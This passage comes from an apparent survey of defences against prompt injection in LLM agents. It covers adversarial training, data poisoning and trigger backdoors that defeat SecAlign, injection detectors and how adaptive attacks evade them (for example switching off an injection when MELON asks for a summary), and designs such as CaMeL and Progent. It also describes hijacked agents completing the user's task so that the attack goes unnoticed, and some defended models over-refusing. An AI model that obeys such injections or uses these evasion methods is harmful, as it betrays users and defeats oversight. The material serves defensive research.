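The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, is more flexible. It ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results. The model may follow an instruction in a tool result if the instruction is consistent with the system prompt and the user's request. The training examples therefore need to include some outside instructions that the model should follow and some that it should ignore.

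It is often hard to tell which instructions are consistent with a request. For example, the instruction "Approve this change" is closely related to a request to review the change, but the person who wrote the change has no right to decide the outcome. Chen, Peng and colleagues warn against confusing relevance to the task with permission from the user, and they consider this version of the problem unsolved. Wallace and colleagues did not publish their training data for the instruction hierarchy. Nasr and colleagues did not include it in the 12 defences they tested, so there is no result from adaptive attacks to compare with the figures for StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

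### Training on fixed attacks

StruQ and SecAlign use injections that the developer prepares before training. Meta SecAlign puts each injection into a fixed template at the beginning or end of the data. A model can do well on such examples by learning to recognise the template, but an attacker can write an injection that looks nothing like it.

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this problem in image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of manipulated images soon failed against new manipulations. They became more robust only when the developer searched for new manipulations during training, and then only to the kinds the search covered.

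This approach, called adversarial training, aims to solve

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, A is the set of attacks that the search can reach, and L is the loss when attack a is added to input x. E is the average over training inputs. The inner step looks for the attack that works best on the current model, and the outer step changes the model to resist it. Once the model resists one trick, the search has to find another.

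Chen, Peng and colleagues applied this to prompt injection. For each training example, an attacker model proposed eight injections, the model in training responded to them, and an LLM judge scored the responses. The attacker then used the scores and comments to write better injections. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the researchers trained the model on the most effective injection. They used 19,157 examples, for a total of about 4.6 million attempts. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

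### A flaw in SecAlign's objective

They also changed the objective. DPO measures progress against the original model's response to the input containing the injection, and that response is the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

Suppose the original model is nine times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one when an injection is present. Without the injection, it is 99 times as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one. Halfway through training, the model is equally likely to give either answer with the injection present. DPO counts this as a large improvement over the original model, so the pressure to improve further weakens.

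The new objective, SecPO, replaces π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x′), where x′ is the same input without the injection. The developer has x′ because they added the injection themselves. The half-trained model still does badly compared with how the original model answers x′, so with β = 0.1, SecPO pushes about 38% harder than DPO on this example. The two objectives are identical when an injection has no effect on the original model, so the extra pressure falls on the examples where injections work.

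The table shows attack success rates for the Llama model, as a share of test examples. Training had not used any of these three attack methods:

| Attack method | DPO, fixed injections | DPO, adversarial training | SecPO, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 attempts | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

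All three models had nearly the same average score on six tests of ordinary ability.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then saved the injections found for Llama and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. Genetic search still succeeded on 60.9% of test examples after training with DPO, but on only 13.3% after training with SecPO. On AgentDojo, the attacker now succeeded on seven of the 80 tasks instead of 63. Training on a fixed set of attacks can therefore work well if the attacks are strong and the training objective is right. Meta SecAlign trained on weak attacks, and its objective further weakened the defence.

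Successful attacks on this model cost $34.90 on average, compared with $5.92 for the original model. That is still very little for someone who wants a security hole in a popular product.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented the attacker's task as part of the user's. In one test, the user asked an agent to repair a Python installation. According to the project's README file, the tests also required a new program that used an outdated, weak security function. The agent repaired the installation, then wrote and ran the program. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether that task was done would not have noticed the attack.

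### Variety matters more than success

An attacker model that succeeds more often does not necessarily provide better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of training attackers by reinforcement learning. Against a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, an attacker trained with PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks, and one trained with RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the Qwen model on each attacker's injections, also by reinforcement learning. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 test tasks against the copy trained on the PISmith attacker's injections, and on 11 against the other copy.

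In the other three comparisons, which used a different model or training method, the gap was only one or two tasks, and PISmith's data gave the better result in one of them. So a high success rate doesn't guarantee good training data, but there is little evidence that it makes the data worse.

The likely explanation is repetition. An attacker rewarded only for success finds a trick that works and uses it everywhere. Both methods can also reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and an attacker can satisfy that by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE has a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, then adds a reward for new strategies:

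r = s × (1 − ES)

Here s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. ES runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the strategies already found explain the new injection. An injection that only rewords an old one gets almost no reward. After three models were trained on injections collected this way, adaptive attacks succeeded against them on 0–10% of the AgentDojo tasks tested.

Adversarial training can also make an agent less useful. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent that finds an injection in a document has to ignore it and still use the rest of the text. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training on the PISmith or RL-Hammer injections, and between 15.5% and 29.9% afterwards. One likely reason is that the usual training gives an agent that stops too early the same reward as one that obeys the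 attacker. PIPETTE's training gives feedback on individual tokens, and its models stayed about as useful as the originals.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied adversarial training to the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against that agent. The attacker could test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an injection in an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this, but wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

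OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker that learned by playing against a group of defender models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled one element, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. It earned a reward for a successful attack, while the defenders earned one for resisting and completing their original task, so they could not win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used computing power comparable to that of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

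OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on its own copy of a public prompt injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, against GPT-5.1, which was several versions old by then. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

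OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished learning, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

The 0.05% figure does not cover indirect injections, which reach a coding agent through a file or a web page. For those, OpenAI reports only that the model scored above 97% on several benchmarks involving developer tools and browsing, so it may have failed up to 3% of the time. Some types of direct injection may also succeed more often than the 0.05% average. For one type, which imitates the model's own reasoning, OpenAI says only that the success rate has fallen from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%.

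OpenAI has not shown that GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an unrelated attacker as well as it resists GPT-Red. The model learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so it should do better against those than against different kinds of attack. The closest outside evidence concerns GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained with the help of GPT-Red's predecessors. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted genetic-search attacks on AgentDojo about as well as their own model, which failed on 8.8% of tasks. On a different benchmark with fixed injections, GPT-5.5 failed 20.8% of the time and their model 7.6%, though the two models ran in different agent software.

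These results are for models from July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since reported further progress, but Chen, Peng and colleagues still do not consider prompt injection solved. They also found that some models built to resist it refuse too many legitimate tasks.

### Poisoned data that weakens resistance

SecAlign trains a model to prefer answering the user's request over answering an injected one. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can teach the opposite. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) made poisoned examples by joining two harmless requests with the sort of text used in injections, then marking the answer to the second request as the better one.

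Researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture. They scored injections from 0 to 1, where a high score meant that the model did the injected task well and neglected the user's. Averaged over 49 pairs of tasks, the score was 0.37 after clean training and 0.70 after poisoned training. For an older Llama model, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.37. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

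This poison makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions in general, including types absent from the poisoned examples. It has no fixed trigger, so anyone could exploit it, not only the person who planted it.

Chen, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that only someone who knows the trigger can use. The three models on which they tested StruQ and SecAlign had already learned it from 2,000 poisoned examples among 100,000. Each example contained a second request with the trigger on both sides, and the target answer responded only to that request. The researchers then gave the models StruQ or SecAlign training, as a developer who knew nothing about the poison might. The table compares the best of the five ordinary injections with an injection surrounded by the trigger, as a share of 500 phishing tests:

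| Model | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, trigger | SecAlign, ordinary | SecAlign, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

The defences probably failed because their training examples never contained the trigger, so the training barely changed the model's response to it. In a second test, where the injected instructions were to produce an advertisement, SecAlign cut the backdoor's success rate to 50% on Mistral but left it at 100% on the other two models.

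The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. On Qwen, 500 worked about as well as 2,000, but with 100 the attack succeeded about 70% of the time before any defence and about 7% after StruQ training. Filters that flag unusually unpredictable text would not have helped, because each poisoned example repeated the user's request, which made the examples more predictable than clean data on average.

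A developer who tested the SecAlign models with ordinary injections would have seen at most two succeed in 500 attempts and concluded that the training had worked.

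## Detectors that screen text for injected instructions

A company can also use a separate program, called an injection detector, to check outside text while an agent is working. This doesn't change the agent's model, so a company that can't retrain its model can still use a detector, and a backdoor in the model won't necessarily affect it. When the detector flags text, the surrounding software can stop the agent, remove the text or add a warning.

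### Classifiers trained on known attacks

The simplest detector is a classifier that labels each piece of text harmless or malicious. Developers build it by fine-tuning a small language model on known injections and ordinary text. Many start from DeBERTa, a Microsoft model designed to analyse text rather than write it. PromptGuard 2, a DeBERTa-based detector from Meta, has 86 million parameters and takes 512 tokens at a time, so a long document has to be checked in pieces.

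Most developers of these classifiers keep their training data private, but *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes the data used to train a detector now called PIGuard. The data came from 20 public datasets and contained 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections. Few of the injections were in formats such as source code and log files, so Li and Liu generated 435 more across 17 formats. That is only about 26 per format, which is little training data for a detector that has to screen code.

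Classifiers trained this way can learn to react to single words. Many known injections tell a model to ignore its instructions, and Protect AI's detector flagged a harmless question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing such words. Four open-source detectors, including Protect AI's and the first PromptGuard, classified fewer than 60% of them correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. This is a serious problem in software development, where many repositories have a file called .gitignore.

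To reduce their trained classifier's bias against particular words, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged showed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across injections, ordinary text and harmless sentences with suspicious words.

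Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports better figures for the company's newer detector, which it says catches 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo, the detector reduced successful attacks by 81.2% while making the agent 3% less useful. Protect AI's detector reduced them by 22.2% with the same loss of usefulness.

Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers on AgentDojo with a search program that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and see the detector's confidence score. An attacker could get the same feedback by downloading three of the detectors. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

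| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard 2 hardly affected ordinary work, but it stopped few attacks. Even the fixed attack succeeded almost as often with PromptGuard 2 as without a detector. Meta reported a much larger reduction on the same benchmark, though it may have used different models and attacks.

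### A test task that an injection should disrupt

DataSentinel doesn't compare text with known attacks. Instead, it lets the text try to hijack a second model that has no tools and can do no harm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, describe the procedure:

1. The detector generates a random key of seven characters.
2. It asks the second model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the outside text.
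3. If the answer contains the key, the detector accepts the text. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags it.

An earlier version of this idea used an ordinary language model, which sometimes repeated the key despite an injection. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the second model to be easier to hijack. They set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker, who looks for a text x that maximises

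−L(k, g(s, x)) − α L(y, f(t, x))

Here g is the second model, s is the test instruction and k is the key. The working model f has the real task t, and y is the answer the attacker wants from it. The attacker wants a text that hijacks f but still lets g pass the test. L measures how far a model's output is from the stated answer, and α sets the balance between these two goals. The developer then trains g to fail the test on the attacker's texts and pass it on clean ones, and the two sides take turns.

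In the original tests, which covered seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising, DataSentinel had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of any type of injection. It did worse when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. An attacker who wants a spam filter to misjudge a message can give it misleading evidence instead of a new task. The same is true of code review and malware analysis. DataSentinel checks whether a text stops a second model from repeating a key, so it might have missed the cover stories that made Gemini call malware benign, because they contained no competing task.

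Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the DataSentinel detector. The attacker had to make a model do a different classification task from the one it was given, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. Its early attempts failed, but it improved quickly after a few partly worked, and it eventually got past the detector in every case. The protected model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

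One successful text described the attacker's task and the real task as parts of the same job. DataSentinel's training may have included few such texts. To save computing time, the training let the simulated attacker change only a string placed between the clean text and a ready-made injection.

### Running the agent without the user's request

MELON looks at what an agent is about to do. If an injection has taken over, the agent's next action should depend on the text it has read and hardly at all on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, test for this by running the model twice:

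1. The agent receives the user's request and the tool results so far, and proposes its next tool calls.
2. The same model receives only the tool results, with a neutral request to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain.
3. The software saves every tool call from the second run, because a hijacked agent may do some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's.
4. If a tool call proposed in the first run closely resembles a saved one, the software stops the agent before it acts.

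Unlike a classifier, MELON lets the agent continue if it has read an injection but is not following it. On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24%. It wrongly stopped 9.28% of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for a DeBERTa classifier. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls.

In all nine of MELON's false positives, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are security risks. But developers routinely ask coding agents to follow AGENTS.md or fix whatever a bug report describes, so MELON's false positive rate could be much higher in software development.

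MELON also can't detect attacks that work through the agent's written answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded it, and 72.7% were of this kind. An assistant that summarises security logs produces only text, so MELON would not protect it from the messages that made GPT-4o mini play down intrusions.

The title of the paper calls MELON "provable". The proof concerns a version that repeats the second run with n different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If a hijacked agent's expected score μ is above the alarm threshold θ, then

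P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the chance of missing the attack is at most about 0.03%. This guarantee is much weaker than the certificates against data poisoning, which hold whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. It assumes that the runs make independent errors and that μ stays above θ, but the attacker chooses the text and can push μ down. Once μ is below θ, extra runs make a miss more likely.

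Nasr and colleagues tested attacks against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker that had not been told about the defence succeeded in 76% of scenarios. Some of its injections happened to cause harmful tool calls only when the user's request was present. An attacker that had been told how MELON works succeeded in 95% by adding a condition that switched the injection off if the model had been asked for a summary.

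### Probes that check tool results

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent run most commands without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "prompt-injection probe" that scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and focus on the user's request.

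Anthropic doesn't explain how its probe works. In research, a probe is usually a small classifier that uses a language model's activations instead of the text. To build a detector for decompiled programs, for example, Crawford and McClure ran each text through a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and averaged the activations in its last layer to get 2,048 numbers. They then trained a small network to classify the text from those numbers, without changing the language model. This lets a small detector use what a much larger model learned in pretraining.

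A probe may respond to the presence of an injection or to its effect on the model. The difference matters in security work because an assistant that analyses attacks will read many injections, and an alarm for each would be useful as evidence but not a reason to stop. *BASIS* (2026) uses separate probes to detect an injection and to predict whether it will work, both while the model is first processing the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) proposes scoring detectors separately on successful and failed attacks. Only 800 of 2,000 attacks succeeded on one of its test models, so a single score for all 2,000 would mostly measure how well a detector spots failed attacks.

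When a detector adds a warning to suspicious text and leaves the text in place, a false positive does little harm and a security analyst can still see the evidence. But the agent can still obey the injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one but follow the same injection when working on a task. A separate check could therefore supply information that the agent would not otherwise use. The general warning that Fu and colleagues put in a coding agent's prompt barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a warning attached to one suspicious passage might work better. Anthropic's article gives no error rates for the probe, although Anthropic has measured attacks on its browser extension with and without safeguards.

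### Attacks that read like ordinary instructions

Many of the injections that got past the classifiers contained nothing obviously hostile. In one, a note described deleting a file as a routine record-keeping step under company policy. Real companies have such policies, and a detector given only the note cannot determine whether this company does.

If a project's maintainer writes an instruction in AGENTS.md and a stranger puts exactly the same words in a bug report, a detector that takes only the text as input must flag both or neither. For sentences that honest people also write, its detection rate therefore equals its false positive rate, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

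The first version of Meta's PromptGuard had a label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped the label because it was "too broad to be useful". PromptGuard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. This should reduce false positives, but it excludes the kind of polite request an adaptive attacker would write.

Some attacks leave no evidence in the text that a detector screens. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired. The harm came from the button's destination, which a detector working from a screenshot could not judge because it was in the page's code and not in the image. The same pop-up could lead to a fake login page or a malicious download. Given up to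 ten rounds of feedback, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over 21 defence set-ups that included prompt warnings and checks on actions as well as detectors.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Even against attackers who don't adapt, a detector with good test scores can be hard to use. Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

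- Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless results.

Published false positive rates are often higher than the hypothetical 1%. *BrowseSafe++* tested detectors on web pages, including thousands built from injections found on real sites. The best general-purpose model wrongly flagged 13.8–15.1% of harmless pages when prompted to act as a detector. A 0.8-billion-parameter model trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35–7.4%, depending on how the page was presented. Harmless benchmark pages may be harder to classify than a company's usual traffic, but security logs are probably harder still.

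If the software stops the agent at every alarm, a false positive is also more likely to interrupt a longer task. An agent that reads 50 harmless results, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of being stopped before it finishes. This helps explain why agents with Protect AI's detector or PIGuard completed so few ordinary tasks.

Alarms are still useful, because a flagged result in the invented example is about 94 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. The company could run a slower check on only the flagged results. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review. In practice, a harmless file that resembles an attack would probably trigger both checks, so more false alarms would remain.

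### CodeSentinel

Code has a structure that ordinary prose lacks, and a detector can use it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, first break a program into its grammatical parts. They then examine the parts where an attacker can most easily hide a message: comments, pieces of quoted text, the names of variables and functions, and blocks of code that attract attention but have little connection to the rest of the program. Each part goes through up to three layers of checks:

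- The first layer applies fixed rules. It looks for phrases that try to override instructions, invisible characters, odd punctuation and disconnected blocks.
- The second layer uses a small language model to measure how improbable the tokens in each part are. It concentrates on the least probable ones, because a short malicious fragment would barely change the average for a whole file.
- The third layer looks for malicious text that seems natural. It replaces a part with something neutral and measures how much a local model's answer changes. To save time, it does this only for the parts that are most surprising in their context.

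CodeSentinel then removes or neutralises flagged content in the copy that the working model reads, leaving the repository unchanged. Its F1 score averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, compared with 0.70 for the next best detector. It cut attack success rates from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. On harmless code, it lowered the share of problems solved in one programming benchmark by 6.2 percentage points.

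Cheng and colleagues also tested three attacks designed by someone who knows how CodeSentinel works. Without them, its score was 0.82:

| Attacker's strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Add 20 surprising but harmless parts to use up the third layer's checks | 0.74 |
| Rewrite the surrounding code so that the malicious part is less surprising | 0.66 |
| Repeat the malicious part, so that neutralising one copy changes little | 0.62 |

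These figures are F1 scores according to the text, but AUROC according to the table's caption. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious part above a random harmless one. It seems the more likely measure, because the paper also gives 0.82 as CodeSentinel's overall AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a score of 0.62 would mean that repeating the malicious part defeats most of the defence.

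The third layer also measures how much text influences the reviewer's answer, not whether the text is hostile. An honest comment explaining that another file checks the input can change that answer as much as a false one, and deleting the honest comment could make the review worse.

### What detectors are still good for

Small classifiers are fast and cheap to run. PromptGuard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and a smaller version, with 22 million parameters, takes 19. Groq, which runs models for other businesses, charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger version. If the million daily tool results in the invented example averaged 1,000 tokens each, checking them all would cost $40 a day, far less than investigating the alarms would.

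Detectors are also useful against attackers who make little effort. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, which describes the first PromptGuard, argues that less motivated attackers usually use common techniques, which are easy to detect, and that a detector can help identify repeat offenders. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful but limited. In their tests with PIGuard, the fixed attack succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios on each of the four models, but PromptGuard 2 did little against it.

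A detector can also add to a model's own resistance, because an attack then has to get past both, but the benefit varies by detector. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector, 49% with PIGuard and 75% with PromptGuard 2.

In Nasr and colleagues' competition for human attackers, MELON lowered the success rate per attempt on five of the six models tested. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. An attacker making 100 independent attempts at the lower rate would still have a 33% chance of at least one success, and a real attacker would learn from the failures. But the company would also have many chances to notice the attack, provided the detector flags some of the failed attempts and somebody checks the alarms.

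## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Trained models and detectors both let some injections through, so a company also has to plan for the ones that succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to do this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that gives the same advice and proposes restricting agents so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant that summarises logs and has no way to send email can't leak data by email, even if an injection in the logs deceives it.

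Ordinary software outside the model can limit what an agent can do, so an attacker can't remove those limits by persuading the model. But the agent needs some permissions to do its job, and an attacker can still misuse those.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, plans an agent's actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

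1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. Separate software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The software records that the address came from an email and is therefore untrusted. Anything computed from the address gets the same label.
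4. Before sending the reminder, the software applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it asks the user to approve the message.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the quarantined model cannot forward anything. At most, the attacker can make the quarantined model return a false address, which the rule in step 4 should catch. Willison's 2023 proposal had the two models but not the labels and rules, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that a false address would have defeated it. CaMeL's labels also record who may read each value, so a rule can stop the agent from sending a private document to the wrong person.

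With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

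A cheaper model did much worse. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no injections, and it completed 49. In 22 cases the program didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's rules blocked the other 26. A user could have approved some of the blocked actions, but would have been interrupted each time.

CaMeL does not try to prevent attacks that only change what an agent writes, such as those that make a summary misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues also found side channels that let an attacker infer private information, for example from whether the program stops with an error.

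### Tasks that are hard to plan in advance

An attacker can influence which branch of a program the agent takes. A CaMeL version of the code reviewer might read a change, ask the quarantined model whether it is safe, and approve it if the answer is yes. The attacker can't add a step to this program, but a misleading comment might change the model's answer from no to yes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where they used fake cookie notices to send an agent to an attacker's website. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports the same limitation. A rule could forbid any approval that depends on untrusted text, but it would block every approval in code review, because the code itself is untrusted.

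Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Since the planning model couldn't see the screen, it had to plan for everything that might appear there. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and the agent never used about half of the plan. At best, the agent achieved 57% of the performance of a leading model without these restrictions.

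Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the steps depend on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a list that Alice emailed, the agent has to read the email to find out what to do. A coding agent fixing a failing test may not know which file to open until it reads the error message. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on changing tasks in which some outside instructions were helpful. Nearly all the defences with almost perfect scores on older benchmarks did much worse on these.

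Security investigations are especially hard to plan in advance. An alert might lead to a log entry, which points to a computer, where a file contains a domain name. The investigator chooses each step based on what the last one revealed, and the attacker may have written any of this evidence. FIDES, a related system, plans one step at a time but still hides tool results from the planning model, so Foerster and colleagues think it has the same problem.

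A company could still write plans for routine alerts. Nikolaou and colleagues built one for examining an alert, confirming which computer is affected, opening a ticket, requesting approval and cutting the computer off from the network. Such a plan is least useful when an intrusion is unfamiliar and the company most needs to investigate.

They also wanted to enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL can't easily do because it checks tool calls one at a time. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. One rule is roughly

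AG(isolate computer ⇒ approval requested)

where AG means "at every point on every path through the plan". CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so this is not a fair measure of CaMeL's security. The rule above also checks only that the plan requests approval. The approval tool itself has to stop the plan if the answer is no.

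The plan that both systems rejected would have blocked an internet address taken from untrusted text. The rule against this makes sense, because an attacker could otherwise trick a company into blocking its own customers. However, security teams usually find the addresses they need to block in logs of hostile activity. More detailed labels might help, since a web server records the connecting address itself but copies the browser name from the attacker's request. Somebody would still have to decide how far to trust each field, though.

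### Progent

Progent lets the agent read untrusted text and plan as it goes, but checks every tool call against a list of permissions for the current task. Unlike CaMeL, it can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate it with the request to do everything on Alice's list:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first permissions. The agent may search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
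2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes permission to read messages and post to Slack. This expands what the agent can do, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the name of the user's Slack account. The model restricts posting to that account, which takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent has no permission to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

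The injection might also trick the model that writes the permissions into proposing email access. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can check logical statements exactly, to compare the old and new permissions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that permissions P allow, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the agent can't gain a permission without approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed it.

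With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the permissions, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the permissions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including injections that requested permission for the attacker's tools, and success rates rose only slightly.

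In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much weaker open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both running the agent and writing the permissions. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
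| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent again stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The weaker model may have written worse permissions than GPT-4o did.

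The result is weak evidence about determined attackers, because the adaptive attack worked less well on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the request sound harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

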